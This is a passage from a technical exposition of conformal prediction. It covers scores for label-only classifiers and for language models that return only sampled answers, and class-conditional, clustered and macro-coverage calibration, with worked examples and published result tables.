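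RANK also can't be used with classifiers that return only a ranking, because it needs the probability of the class in position r for every input. Without these probabilities, a user could break the ties at random, which is smoothing, or use frequencies again. For each top class, the user would estimate from separate labelled data how often the class in each position is the true one. If the third class is right in 10% of cases with "wolf" at the top and 1% of those with "canary" at the top, a score of one minus this frequency adds a third class to the wolf lists before the canary lists. The lists can then differ in length by more than one class, and the table of frequencies is easier to fill than a full confusion matrix if the user groups all positions beyond, say, the fifth.

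### Scores computed from the inputs

Frequencies and rankings both start from the classifier's output. But a nonconformity score is a function of the input x as well as the class y, so it can use the input directly. Gammerman and Vovk describe a score based on nearest neighbours, which needs no probabilities at all:

s(x, y) = (sum of the distances from x to the k nearest cases of class y) / (sum of the distances from x to the k nearest cases of other classes)

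The score is small if x lies among cases of class y and large if it lies among cases of other classes. Suppose k is 1 and a handwritten digit is at distance 3 from the nearest 4, 4 from the nearest 9 and 6 from the nearest 7, and all other digits are further away. The scores are 3/4 = 0.75 for a 4, 4/3 = 1.33 for a 9 and 6/3 = 2 for a 7. A nearest-neighbour classifier would return only "4", but the distances also show that 9 is the next most plausible label and how much further away the nearest 9 is.

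Gammerman and Vovk used this score with full conformal prediction on the USPS dataset of handwritten digits, which has 7,291 training images and 2,007 test images. The nearest-neighbour classifier had an error rate of 2.2%. This is above the 1% allowed at 99% coverage, so the two-valued score, which uses only the classifier's labels, would return all ten digits for every image. With the same classifier and data, the distance ratio gave sets of at most one digit for more than 95% of the test images at that coverage level.

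In another run, Gammerman and Vovk predicted all 9,298 digits one at a time, adding each to the data once its label was known. With a coverage target of 97.5%, about 2.5% of the sets missed the true digit, and about 3% contained more than one digit.

Distances between raw pixels work for small, centred digits, but two photographs of the same animal can differ in almost every pixel. For such data, researchers measure distances between embeddings, the lists of numbers that a trained network uses to represent its inputs. *Uncertainty-Aware Transformers* (2026) applies a ratio of this kind to the embeddings of language models. It compares each new text with the nearest training examples of the candidate class and of all other classes, using only training examples that the model classified correctly, to reduce noise. It doesn't filter the calibration cases this way. Dropping the misclassified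 ones would remove many of the highest scores and make the threshold too low to guarantee coverage.

*DANCE* (2026) combines two neighbour-based scores on image embeddings. One depends only on the order of the neighbours, so it treats sparse and dense regions alike. The other sums the neighbours' similarities, which is meant to make rare classes easier to reach.

Embeddings don't always make up for missing probabilities. Boman computed the mean-distance score, the distance to the average calibration case of a class, on both the embeddings and the probabilities from a ResNet-50. With cosine distance on CIFAR-100, the embeddings gave slightly smaller sets than the probabilities (2.78 classes against 3.05). On ImageNet, they gave sets more than twice as large (18.58 against 8.53). The choice of distance mattered even more. With an EfficientNet-B0 on ImageNet, the embeddings gave sets of 20 classes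 with cosine distance and 646 of the 1,000 classes with Euclidean distance.

A company that hides its classifier's probabilities is unlikely to share its embeddings. The user can compute embeddings with a separate, openly available network, but a score based only on these does not use the output of the company's classifier, which may be much better than the user's network. To use both, the user can multiply the returned label's score by a constant below 1, so that this label enters the prediction set at a lower threshold than its distances alone would require. The user can choose the constant on separate data, and the coverage guarantee holds for any value. A more thorough method is to train a small model that takes the returned label and the embedding as inputs and outputs a probability for every class. The user can then apply LAC or any other score to these continuous outputs.

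### Does conformal prediction need continuous outputs?

The coverage guarantee does not depend on continuous scores. Its proof holds for any score, and Shafer and Vovk write in *A tutorial on conformal prediction* (2007) that the method works with "any method of point prediction", which includes classifiers that return a single label.

Continuity does matter for some results of Chzhen and colleagues, which assume that the true probability of each class varies continuously from input to input. Under this assumption, the best prediction sets exist, are unique and involve no randomness. Someone who has only the returned label can't rely on this result, because the class probabilities given that label take only a few values.

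In the example with labels A, B and C, the smallest fixed sets that reach a target of 95% have an average size of 1.67. Both the sets {A, B}, {B, C} and {C} and the sets {A}, {A, B, C} and {C} achieve this, the latter with coverage of exactly 95%. A random rule that starts from {A}, {B, C} and {C} and adds B to the first set with probability 5/9 also has coverage of exactly 95%, but its average size is 1.52. Lack of continuity therefore adds 0.15 classes to the average size here, while using the two-valued score instead of the frequencies adds 1.33.

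A score can also be made continuous without becoming more informative. In the ten-class example at the start of this section, the user could add a tiny random number to each class's score, which would make the score continuous and coverage almost exactly 95%. But each of the nine other classes would still enter the set with probability 0.375, independently of the input, and the average size would still be 4.375. Suppose instead the user knew that, for every returned label, one particular other class was the true class in five of the eight percentage points of error. Sets containing the returned label and that class would give 97% coverage, even though the score would take only a few values.

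A label-only classifier does not indicate which other classes are plausible. Continuous outputs are the most convenient source of this information, but labelled data can also supply some of it for each returned label. Separating easy cases from hard ones that share a label requires the input itself or further output from the model, so no method that builds sets from the returned label alone can do it, whether or not the method is conformal.

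## Models that return only sampled answers

When a language model's probabilities are hidden, the frequency of each answer across repeated samples can stand in for them. The model generates its words partly at random, and frequent answers tend to have high probability. Su, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *API Is Enough*, checked this on 2,000 trivia questions with Llama-2-7B, an open model whose probabilities they could read. They sampled 20 answers per question and found that an answer's average probability rose with its frequency.

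A user can build a graded score by asking the question K times, merging answers that mean the same thing, and counting how often each answer appears. The frequency score of an answer is one minus its share of the K samples, which is LAC with frequencies in place of probabilities. The rank score is the answer's position when the answers are sorted from most to least frequent. *Conformal Cascade* (Dou, Lian and Li, 2026) gives the example of a multiple-choice question that a model answers 16 times.

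| Answer | Count | Frequency score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.375 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 0.75 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 0.9375 | 3 or 4 |
| D | 1 | 0.9375 | 3 or 4 |

A threshold of 0.5 on the frequency score gives the set {A}, and a threshold of 0.8 gives {A, B}. No threshold on the frequency score can include C without D. The rank score separates C and D only by breaking their tie at random.

The coverage proof applies to these scores if every question gets fresh samples from the same model with the same settings. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (Mouzouni, 2026) proves that coverage still holds when the number of samples varies between questions, if the same stopping rule applies to all of them and doesn't use the true answer. Taking ten samples per calibration question and a variable number for new questions would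 break exchangeability. Stopping early saves little, since Mouzouni's rule for stopping once the leading answer is 95% certain needs at least 53 samples, even if they all agree.

### Merging equivalent answers

A language model can word one answer in many ways. Suppose ten sampled answers to an arithmetic problem are "43" four times, "42" three times, "42.0" twice and "forty-two" once. If each wording is counted separately, 43 ranks first, but merging the equivalent answers puts 42 first with six samples.

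Software can merge equivalent answers by fixed rules when they are numbers, option letters or program code. For free text, it can group answers with similar embeddings, or a second language model can group them. In Mouzouni's test on a film-recommendation task, matching GPT-4.1's answers to the listed options reduced the average prediction set from 1.81 answers to 1.10.

Poor merging doesn't invalidate the guarantee, but it can make it less useful. If the procedure splits one answer into several, the sets usually get larger. If it puts right and wrong answers in the same group, the set is only guaranteed to contain the group that includes the right answer.

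### Separating answers with equal counts

Sample frequencies are rough estimates of probabilities. Su and colleagues calculate that estimating a probability to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, can take 9,604 samples. Conformal prediction needs only the order of the scores, so they propose taking far fewer, for instance 30. The drawback is that many answers then share the same few scores. Their remedy was to add two finer measures to the frequency F:

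s = −F + λ₁·H − λ₂·S

H is the entropy of the answer frequencies for the question, divided by the logarithm of the number of samples. It is 0 if all samples agree and 1 if they all differ. S is the similarity in meaning between the answer and the most frequent answer, computed from embeddings. The formula omits S for the most frequent answer itself. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ come from separate validation data.

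Suppose the leading answer has six of ten samples on each of two questions. On the first question the remaining four samples all give the same answer, and on the second they split evenly between two answers. The leading answers have equal frequencies, but the entropies are 0.29 and 0.41. With λ₁ = 1 the scores are −0.31 and −0.19, so the leading answer to the first question enters its prediction set at a lower threshold. Entropy is the same for every answer to a given question, so it can't separate them. The similarity term can, because it favours answers closer in meaning to the leading one.

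Su and colleagues tested the score on multiple-choice questions and on open questions from TriviaQA and WebQuestions, a set of questions that people typed into a search engine. They compared it with methods that use the model's probabilities, including ordinary split conformal prediction and conformal language modelling, which also calibrates when to stop sampling. The table gives average set sizes for Llama-2-13B, a model from 2023.

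| Dataset | α | Su and colleagues | Split conformal with probabilities | Conformal language modelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.20 | 2.19 | 2.25 | 2.29 |
| TriviaQA | 0.30 | 1.08 | 1.21 | 1.28 |
| WebQuestions | 0.35 | 5.33 | 4.61 | 4.54 |
| WebQuestions | 0.40 | 2.68 | 3.01 | 2.86 |
| WebQuestions | 0.50 | 1.06 | 1.39 | 1.27 |

The sampled score gave the smallest sets in every row but one. This doesn't show that counts are better than probabilities, because the score also includes entropy and similarity, which the other methods did not use. Two phrasings of the same written answer can also have very different probabilities.

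The error levels in the table are much higher than the usual 10%. Su and colleagues assign an infinite score to any true answer that never appears among the samples. To reach 90% coverage with a finite threshold, the samples would have to include the true answer for about 90% of the questions.

### When the true answer has a count of zero

Samples can miss an answer even if the model gives it a fair probability. If that probability is 0.1, the chance that every independent sample misses the answer is 35% with 10 samples, 19% with 16, and 0.5% with 50. If the probability is 0.01, even 50 samples miss it about 60% of the time.

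The consequences depend on whether the user knows the possible answers in advance. On a multiple-choice question, the user can still include unsampled options, but they all enter the set together because each has a frequency score of 1. Coverage can therefore reach any target, though with large sets. On an open question, an unsampled answer can't enter the set, so coverage can't exceed the share of questions for which the model samples the true answer at least once, however small the user makes α.

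Dou and colleagues studied multiple-choice questions, using a system that first samples 16 answers from a small model. If the prediction set contains exactly one answer, the system returns it. Otherwise, it samples 16 answers from a larger model. Answer frequencies are multiples of 1/16, so the score has only 17 possible values. They tested pairs of models from four families on 18 benchmarks. The table shows how often the final set missed the true answer for the Llama pair, which has 3 and 8 billion parameters.

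| Benchmark | α = 0.05 | α = 0.10 | α = 0.20 | α = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 0% | 0% | 19.4% | 29.5% |
| AGI-Eval (standardised exams) | 0% | 0% | 16.9% | 29.8% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 22.3% |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 0% | 8.7% | 21.0% | 29.8% |
| MedMCQA (medicine) | 0% | 13.0% | 25.4% | 35.1% |

At α = 0.1, the prediction sets contained the true answer for all 8,423 MMLU-Pro test questions, so coverage was 100% instead of 90%. But the small model's typical set contained all ten options, and on GPQA-Diamond it contained all four. At this α, if the true answer was never sampled in more than a tenth of the calibration questions, the threshold is 1 and every option enters every set. The miss rate was zero in 22 of the 72 combinations of benchmark and model family. At α = 0.2, the threshold on MMLU-Pro fell below 1, which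 excluded all the unsampled options at once and raised the miss rate to 19.4%. Ties cause this jump even though the score has 17 values rather than two or three.

On MedMCQA, the sets missed at a rate above α. The system's guarantee is weaker because it uses two thresholds, and each may fail in a fraction α of cases. At α = 0.1, the proven limit on the miss rate is therefore 20%, and the highest rate in any combination was 13.8%.

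More samples would give a finer grid of scores and fewer counts of zero, but the compute required rises in proportion. It takes less compute to give the unsampled options different scores, for example by asking the model once to rank all the options. A set could then include the most plausible unsampled option without the others.

### A slot for "none of the sampled answers"

Open questions have no list of options, so Mouzouni instead adds a warning flag, which means "none of the sampled answers", to the end of each ranking. If the samples contain R different answers, the flag has rank R + 1. The score of a calibration question is the rank of its first acceptable answer, or R + 1 if the samples contain none. The threshold M is the k-th smallest of these scores, with k as before, and the set for a new question is the first M entries in its ranking.

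All scores are now finite, and the usual rank argument gives a cover-or-abstain guarantee. With probability at least 1 − α, either the set contains an acceptable answer, or the samples contain no acceptable answer and the set contains the flag. A set with the flag also lists sampled answers, so the system doesn't abstain in the ordinary sense.

In Mouzouni's example, seven of ten sampled answers to a multiple-choice question are B and three are C. The table compares this question with one for which all ten sampled answers are B.

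| Samples | Ranking | Set if M = 1 | Set if M = 2 | Set if M = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seven B, three C | B, C, flag | {B} | {B, C} | {B, C, flag} |
| ten B | B, flag | {B} | {B, flag} | {B, flag} |

With M = 2, the unanimous question gets the flag and the divided one does not, though most users would expect the reverse. The flag's rank depends only on how many different answers the samples contain. Whenever M is 2 or more, every unanimous question gets the flag, including those the model answers correctly.

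Mouzouni tested the method with ten samples per question on five benchmarks: GSM8K (school mathematics), TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions), MMLU, a film-recommendation task from BigBench, and HumanEval (programming). The five models were GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Small, all from the first half of 2025. The table gives the results for GPT-4.1 at a target of 90%. The ceiling is the share of questions for which at least one of 20 samples was acceptable.

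| Benchmark | M | Coverage | Ceiling | Covered or correctly flagged | Sets with the flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1 | 95.6% | 97.6% | 95.6% | 0% |
| TruthfulQA | 1 | 97.6% | 99.5% | 97.6% | 0% |
| MMLU | 2 | 83.8% | 84.8% | 98.0% | 88.6% |
| BigBench | 2 | 79.2% | 79.2% | 97.6% | 89.6% |
| HumanEval | 2 | 70.7% | 73.2% | 96.3% | 72.0% |

On GSM8K, the most frequent answer was right for about 95% of the calibration questions, so M is 1 and coverage equals that answer's accuracy. With a continuous score and 500 calibration questions, coverage would exceed the target by at most 0.2 percentage points, but here it exceeds the target by 5.6. The excess does no harm, because a set with one answer can only shrink by becoming empty.

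On MMLU, BigBench and HumanEval, the most frequent answer was right less than 90% of the time, so M rose to 2. Coverage fell short of 90% because the samples often contained no acceptable answer. The cover-or-abstain guarantee still held, but only because 72% to 90% of the sets were flagged. On MMLU, 89% of the sets were flagged although the most frequent answer was right about 80% of the time, so a user can't tell from the flag which answers to doubt.

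The sets for HumanEval and TruthfulQA are also less useful than they seem, because they contain verdicts on the answers. On HumanEval, the merging step runs each program against tests and groups the programs into "pass" and various kinds of failure. On TruthfulQA, a language model sorts the answers into "correct" and "incorrect". Someone who could already obtain these verdicts for a new question would have little need for a prediction set.

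Mouzouni also compared the rank score with the frequency score on the same samples. For GPT-4.1-nano on GSM8K, the frequency score had 92.4% coverage with 1.02 answers per set, and the rank score had 95.0% with 1.35. This model's most frequent answer was right almost exactly 90% of the time, so M was unstable. It was 1 for 82 of 100 random divisions of the data and 2 for the other 18. The frequency score allows thresholds between these two levels.

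The finer score did not help on MMLU, where the same model's coverage was 72.0% with frequencies and 71.2% with ranks. The frequency threshold had reached 1, so coverage computed from the scores alone was 100%, because the true answer's score was within the threshold even when the samples didn't contain that answer. Better scores can reduce the excess from ties, but the prediction set still can't include an answer the model never produced.

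### Reliability levels

Mouzouni also proposes a single number, the reliability level, for each combination of model and task. It is the number of calibration questions whose most frequent answer is acceptable, divided by n + 1. This is the highest target coverage at which M is still 1, meaning that the set contains only the most frequent answer. For GPT-4.1 on GSM8K, the most frequent answer was acceptable for 474 of the 500 calibration questions, so the reliability level is 474/501, or 94.6%.

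| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | TruthfulQA | BigBench | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 94.6% | 83.4% | 96.8% | 75.4% | 69.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 96.0% | 81.6% | – | – | – |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 89.8% | 66.5% | – | – | – |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 95.4% | 66.7% | 85.3% | – | – |
| Mistral Small | 93.8% | 77.8% | 84.8% | – | – |

The levels range from 66.5% to 96.8%. Despite its conformal definition, each level is almost the same as the accuracy of a majority vote on the calibration questions, which is that count divided by n. The level is an estimate, not a guaranteed minimum, and Mouzouni calculates that it overstates the true accuracy for 40% to 47% of calibration sets. Mouzouni therefore adds a 95% lower confidence limit, which is 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points below the level.

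The highest level, 96.8% for GPT-4.1 on TruthfulQA, has the weakest support because GPT-4.1 graded its own answers without reference answers. When it acted as a judge on the four benchmarks with known answers, it approved between 77% and 94% of its own wrong answers.

### Questions whose answer the model can produce

The ceiling on coverage can be much lower on obscure factual questions. Azizi (2026), in *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation*, calls a question matchable if its reference answer matches one of the groups of sampled answers. In these experiments, the model wrote five clarified versions of each question and answered each version ten times, giving 50 answers per question. The score is the APS score with u = 0, computed from the groups' shares of the answers and divided by a weight that grows as the answers disagree more. The table shows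 the results for Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, at a target coverage of 90%.

| Dataset | Matchable questions | Coverage | Average set size |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigInst (ambiguous instructions) | 100% | 93.5% | 1.00 |
| TriviaQA | 81.1% | 81.1% | 1.82 |
| OpenNQ (search-engine questions) | 70.0% | 70.0% | 1.20 |
| AmbigQA (ambiguous questions) | 66.7% | 66.7% | 1.30 |
| PopQA (facts about many entities) | 53.3% | 53.3% | 1.74 |
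| SimpleQA (hard short facts) | 36.7% | 36.7% | 1.77 |

Azizi tested three models on these six datasets, and coverage equalled the share of matchable questions in 16 of the 18 model-dataset combinations. Small sets do not indicate precision here. On SimpleQA, the sets averaged fewer than two answers but missed the reference answer 63% of the time, because the model kept returning the same few wrong answers.

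Azizi proves that if the user calibrates only on matchable questions, the set for a new matchable question contains the reference answer with probability at least 1 − α. This guarantee excludes unmatchable questions, for which the set never contains the reference answer. The user cannot tell whether a new question is matchable without knowing its answer. On PopQA, where 53.3% of the questions were matchable, a 90% conditional guarantee ensures only about 48% coverage over all questions.

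Other sampling methods impose the same restriction, but less obviously. Azizi points out that ConU, a method from 2024, requires every calibration question to have a correct candidate and assumes that every new question has one too. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, call this assumption unrealistic.

Azizi's alternative is to predict from a question's wording whether it will be matchable, and to calibrate only on the questions that are predicted to be. If a share ρ of these selected questions turn out to be unmatchable, coverage over all the selected questions is between 1 − α − ρ and 1 − ρ. With α = 0.1 and ρ = 0.2, for example, coverage is between 70% and 80%. Unlike matchability itself, the prediction is available before anyone knows the answer, and the user can estimate ρ on labelled data.

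In the experiments, which added two larger Qwen3 models, average coverage was 74% among the questions that passed and 65% over all questions. Coverage was higher in the first group because the method selected easier questions, not because it improved any answers, and it was still below 90%. The predictor was also weak. Given one matchable and one unmatchable question, it ranked them correctly about 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

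The samples give better evidence. Azizi trained a detector that uses the 50 answers to decide when to add a flag like Mouzouni's. It flagged 46% of the questions, and 57% of those were unmatchable. Coverage was 92% when correct flags were counted as successes. A simpler rule based on the Good–Turing estimate flagged 88% of the questions, and only 37% of those were unmatchable. The Good–Turing estimate is calculated from the answers that appear exactly once, and it approximates the share of the model's possible output that is still unseen. That estimated share is zero when a model gives the same wrong answer 50 times, so it is a poor guide to whether the samples contain the correct answer.

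A larger model raised the ceiling only a little. Over all six datasets, 61% of questions were matchable for Qwen3-8B and 66% for Qwen3-32B, which has four times as many parameters. Both models are small by the standards of late 2026, and models that know more facts should have higher ceilings.

### What token probabilities would add

Access to the model's probabilities helps most when the possible answers are known. Options that never appear in 16 samples all have a frequency of zero, but their probabilities can still differ, for example 0.02 for one and 0.0001 for another. Dou and colleagues expect probability-based scores to give smaller prediction sets than frequencies at the same error level, though they did not test this.

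*Conformal Prediction Sets for Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (Kotla and Kotla, 2025) tests prediction sets for the first token of the correct answer to a reading-comprehension question. The possible answers are the 256,000 tokens, or fragments of text, from which the model Gemma-2B builds its output. Every token has a probability, so sampling doesn't limit coverage. APS reached 91.2% coverage at a target of 90%, but its sets contained 847 tokens on average, because of the long tail of tiny probabilities that also inflates APS sets on ImageNet. Removing implausible tokens and sharpening the probabilities reduced the average to 4.3 tokens, with 89.7% coverage. But Kotla and Kotla chose the amount of sharpening on the calibration data, so the 90% guarantee doesn't strictly apply to the smaller sets.

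Access to probabilities doesn't remove the ceiling on coverage for whole answers to open questions. Nobody can list and score every possible sentence, so the candidates still have to come from the model. Conformal language modelling, for example, uses probabilities but still samples its candidates.

Xu and colleagues avoid the problem by giving up prediction sets. Their method produces one answer and either shows it or replies "I don't know". It computes an uncertainty score from the token probabilities and adjusts it with measurements of the network's internal states, meant to show how much stored knowledge shaped the answer. The method replies "I don't know" when the adjusted score exceeds a threshold. This threshold is a conformal quantile of the calibration questions' uncertainty scores, so the model answers at least a chosen share of questions. Across six datasets, an average of 75.0%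 of the answers it gave were correct.

They also derive a lower limit on the share of shown answers that are correct. The limit treats the accuracy observed on the calibration set as the true accuracy, so it is only approximate when that set is small. The method doesn't need the true answer to be among a list of candidates, but it offers no alternatives when its single answer is wrong. In this form, it also requires access to the probabilities and internal states.

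## What average coverage hides

Marginal coverage of 90% allows coverage to differ widely between groups of cases. If coverage is 95% on nine tenths of the cases and 45% on the rest, the average is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%. The guarantee holds even though the prediction sets for the second group miss the true class 55% of the time.

*Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes* gives the example of a system that suggests diagnoses from CT scans of the head. Its prediction sets could contain the right diagnosis 90% of the time without ever including intracranial haemorrhage, which is rare and can be fatal. On ImageNet, with a target of 90%, coverage was 89.8% over all photographs, but 99.2% for flamingos and 50.8% for water jugs.

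A user may want coverage of 1 − α for their particular calibration set, for every class, or even for every input.

### Coverage with one particular calibration set

The guarantee averages over all the calibration sets the user might have drawn. In practice the user draws one, and its threshold applies to every later case. Coverage given that calibration set is the share of an endless supply of new cases whose prediction sets contain the true class. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that if the data are independent draws, the scores have no ties and (1 − α)(n + 1) is a whole number, this coverage follows the distribution

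Beta((1 − α)(n + 1), α(n + 1)).

To see why, replace each score by the share of all cases that score at or below it. These shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Coverage is the share that belongs to the threshold, so it is the k-th smallest of n independent uniform numbers, which has this Beta distribution. Its mean is 1 − α and its variance is α(1 − α)/(n + 2). For α = 0.1, this gives:

| Calibration cases | Standard deviation of coverage | Chance of coverage below 88% | Chance of coverage below 85% |
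|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 3.0 percentage points | 24% | 6% |
| 999 | 0.9 percentage points | 2% | almost zero |

A user who can't accept this risk can set a stricter target. With 99 calibration cases, being 95% sure of at least 90% coverage requires using the 95th smallest score as the threshold instead of the 90th, which means a target of 95%. With 999 cases, a target of about 91.5% is enough.

Ties never make low coverage more likely than the Beta distribution implies, but they can make coverage vary sharply from one calibration set to another. Suppose a label-only classifier is right 85% of the time, the target coverage is 90% and there are 99 calibration cases. In 6% of calibration sets, the classifier gets at least 90 cases right, so each prediction set contains only the predicted label and coverage is 85%. In the other 94%, each prediction set contains every class and coverage is 100%.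 With a continuous score, the chance of coverage below 85% is also 6%, but otherwise coverage is usually close to 90%.

Exchangeability alone is not enough for this result. Suppose the scores are 100 cards numbered from 1 to 100, dealt in random order, and the first 99 are the calibration scores. These determine the last card, so coverage given the calibration set is either 0% or 100%, although it averages 90% over all deals.

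Full conformal prediction has no such guarantee, even for independent data. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct a score for continuous inputs that gives zero coverage for nearly a fraction α of large datasets. The score is artificial, and they expect scores used in practice to behave better.

### A separate threshold for each class

Marginal coverage is the average of the coverage of each class, weighted by how common the class is. A rare class therefore hardly affects it. Class-conditional coverage is the stronger requirement that

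P(Y ∈ C(X) | Y = y) ≥ 1 − α for every class y.

Calibrating each class separately guarantees coverage within each class. The user groups the calibration cases by true class and computes a threshold q̂_y from the n_y cases of class y, with the usual formula. The prediction set includes every class whose score is at or below that class's threshold. The usual rank argument applies within each class, because a new case whose true class is y is exchangeable with the calibration cases of class y.

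The photograph in the earlier example had LAC scores of 0.45 for cat, 0.70 for fox, 0.90 for dog and 0.95 for wolf. Suppose α is 0.1, the thresholds for cat, fox and dog are 0.50, 0.80 and 0.85, and the calibration set contains only six wolves, which is too few for a finite threshold. Every prediction set then includes wolf. The set for this photograph is {cat, fox, wolf}, although the classifier assigns dog twice the probability of wolf.

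Each class now needs the minimum number of calibration cases that previously applied to the whole calibration set, which is 9 at α = 0.1 and 19 at α = 0.05. If 200 of 1,000 classes have fewer, every prediction set contains at least those 200 classes.

A class can have the minimum number of calibration cases and still get an unreliable threshold. With ten cases and α = 0.1, the threshold is the largest of the ten scores, and coverage of the class follows a Beta(10, 1) distribution. Its average is 91%, but the chance that it is below 80% is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. With 1,000 such classes, around 107 would have coverage below 80%, even though the method guarantees 90% for each class on average over calibration sets. *Empirically Validating Conformal Prediction on Modern Vision Architectures Under Distribution Shift* (2023) reports this problem on a collection of plant photographs. Calibrating each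 species separately reduced the number of species with low coverage but did not eliminate them, partly because the calibration and test sets for each species were small.

Separate thresholds also depend on finely graded scores. A label-only classifier gives a two-valued score, so each class's threshold is either 0 or 1. If the classifier recognises enough of a class's calibration cases, that class enters a set only when the classifier returns it. Otherwise, the class enters every set. A classifier that recognises fewer than 90% of the cases in each of 300 classes would therefore put roughly those 300 classes in every set.

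### Sharing data between similar classes

In 2023, *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes* introduced clustered calibration as a compromise between a single threshold and one threshold per class. The method uses part of the calibration data to group classes with similar score distributions. It describes each class by several percentiles of its scores, from the 50th to the 90th, and forms the groups with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. It then uses the rest of the calibration data to set one threshold for each group. Classes with too few cases to place in a group get the threshold for the whole calibration set.

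Coverage is at least 1 − α for each group as a whole. For a single class in a group, it is at least 1 − α − ε, where ε is the largest difference between the cumulative score distributions of any two classes in that group. The user doesn't know ε, so the second bound doesn't guarantee any particular level of coverage for a class.

The table gives ImageNet results for the LAC score at a target of 90%. Each cell shows the average difference between a class's coverage and 90%, in percentage points, followed by the average set size in brackets.

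| Average calibration cases per class | Single threshold | One threshold per class | Clustered thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.2 (1.9) | 7.7 (354.4) | 4.9 (2.5) |
| 20 | 5.2 (1.9) | 5.4 (23.0) | 3.9 (2.7) |
| 50 | 5.3 (1.9) | 3.4 (5.1) | 3.1 (2.6) |
| 75 | 5.2 (1.9) | 2.8 (4.2) | 2.8 (2.7) |

The minimum of nine cases explains most of the 354 classes in the top row. When the number of cases per class varies randomly around ten, about a third of the 1,000 classes have fewer than nine and are therefore included in every prediction set. At 75 cases per class, separate and clustered thresholds give equally even coverage, but clustered thresholds produce smaller sets.

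APS, which is designed to adapt to hard inputs, had a difference of only 2.6 points with a single threshold, but its sets averaged 26 classes. The paper recommends a single threshold when most classes have fewer than about ten cases, one threshold per cluster of classes when there are 20 to 75 cases per class, and one per class when even the rarest class has about 100 cases.

### Long-tailed classes

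Clustering helps little when most classes are too rare to be placed in a group. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (Ding, Fermanian and Salmon, 2025) studies two such datasets. Pl@ntNet-300K has photographs of 1,081 plant species, and iNaturalist-2018 covers 8,142 species of plants, animals and other organisms. The table gives the paper's results for Pl@ntNet-300K at a target of 90% marginal coverage.

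| Method | Average set size | Species with coverage of 50% or less |
|---|---|---|
| LAC, single threshold | 1.57 | 421 |
| LAC, one threshold per species | 780 | 0 |
| Prevalence-adjusted score, single threshold | 2.57 | 180 |

The species counts are rough because 69% of the species have fewer than ten test images, and a species with one test image can only have a measured coverage of 0% or 100%. Even so, it is clear that the standard sets are short and miss many rare species, while sets with separate thresholds contain most of the species in the dataset. On iNaturalist, the sets with separate thresholds averaged 7,430 species.

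The prevalence-adjusted score is −p(y | x)/p(y), where p(y | x) is the model's probability for the class and p(y) is the class's share of the training images. The minus sign makes likely classes score low. Suppose a common plant makes up 5% of the training images and has a probability of 0.60 for a new photograph, while a rare plant makes up 0.01% and has a probability of 0.02. The ratios p(y | x)/p(y) are 12 and 200, so the rare plant enters the prediction set first.

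This score is designed for high macro-coverage, the unweighted average of coverage across classes. Adding a class to an input's set raises macro-coverage in proportion to p(y | x)/p(y), so this ratio is optimal for macro-coverage by the same argument that shows LAC is optimal for marginal coverage. With the usual threshold, however, the method guarantees only marginal coverage.

Ding and colleagues also propose a weighted average of the two kinds of threshold, τ·q̂_y + (1 − τ)·q̂, after replacing any infinite q̂_y with 1, the highest possible LAC score. Reducing τ from 1 to 0.99 cut the average set from 780 species to 7.6 on Pl@ntNet and from 7,430 to 55.8 on iNaturalist. This small change has a large effect because the model gives rare species tiny probabilities for most photographs. If q̂ is 0.9 and q̂_y is 1, the new threshold is 0.999, so a species is included only when its probability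 is at least 0.001, whereas at a threshold of 1 it would always be included. This works only if the model's output distinguishes such small probabilities.

The averaged threshold guarantees marginal coverage of only 1 − 2α, because it excludes the true class only when that class scores above q̂ or q̂_y, and each of these happens with probability at most α. In the experiments, coverage was close to 1 − α. Ding and colleagues could get close to 1 − 2α only with an artificial example in which the scores take few values and differ greatly between classes.

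Bhattacharyya, Ding and Barber (2026), in *Conformal prediction with macro-coverage guarantees*, proved the first guarantee for macro-coverage itself. Their method gives every class the same total weight in the calibration set, so each case from a rare class counts for more. The threshold is the score at which the cumulative weight reaches 1 − α, after α is reduced slightly. With 330 classes and five calibration cases in the rarest, the reduction is 1/(330 × 5), or about 0.0006. A class with no calibration cases is treated as having an infinite score, so if such classes make up more than a fraction α of the total weight, every prediction set contains every class. The user may lower the weights of these classes after seeing how many cases each class has, but the guarantee then covers the reweighted average.

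One test of the method used 330 Pl@ntNet species with enough images to measure coverage reliably. At a macro-coverage target of 95%, the sets averaged 4.4 species with the prevalence-adjusted score and 9.2 with LAC, compared with 263.4 for separate thresholds. Another test counted the 33 rarest species ten times as much as the others. Standard sets had 90% marginal coverage but only 65.6% weighted coverage, which the weighted method raised to the target of 90%.

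Macro-coverage is still an average, though. If 297 of the 330 species have 100% coverage and the other 33 have none, macro-coverage is 90%.

### Why no method can cover every input

The strongest requirement is coverage for each individual input:

P(Y ∈ C(X) | X = x) ≥ 1 − α for every x.

If the inputs take only a few values, such as the answers to a short questionnaire, the user can calibrate separately for each value. But if the inputs are continuous, no value occurs twice. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that any method that meets the requirement for every distribution must include each class with probability at least 1 − α, whatever the input. With 1,000 classes and α = 0.1, the sets contain at least 900 classes on average, so they are no smaller than the sets that random scores would produce.

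The proof changes the data in a way that the method can't detect. Let x be any input and y any class, even an implausible one for x. Suppose each case has a tiny probability ε of being replaced by this pair. In the altered data, x practically always has the label y, because x had probability zero before the change. A method that guarantees coverage for every input must therefore include y in the set for x with probability at least 1 − α.

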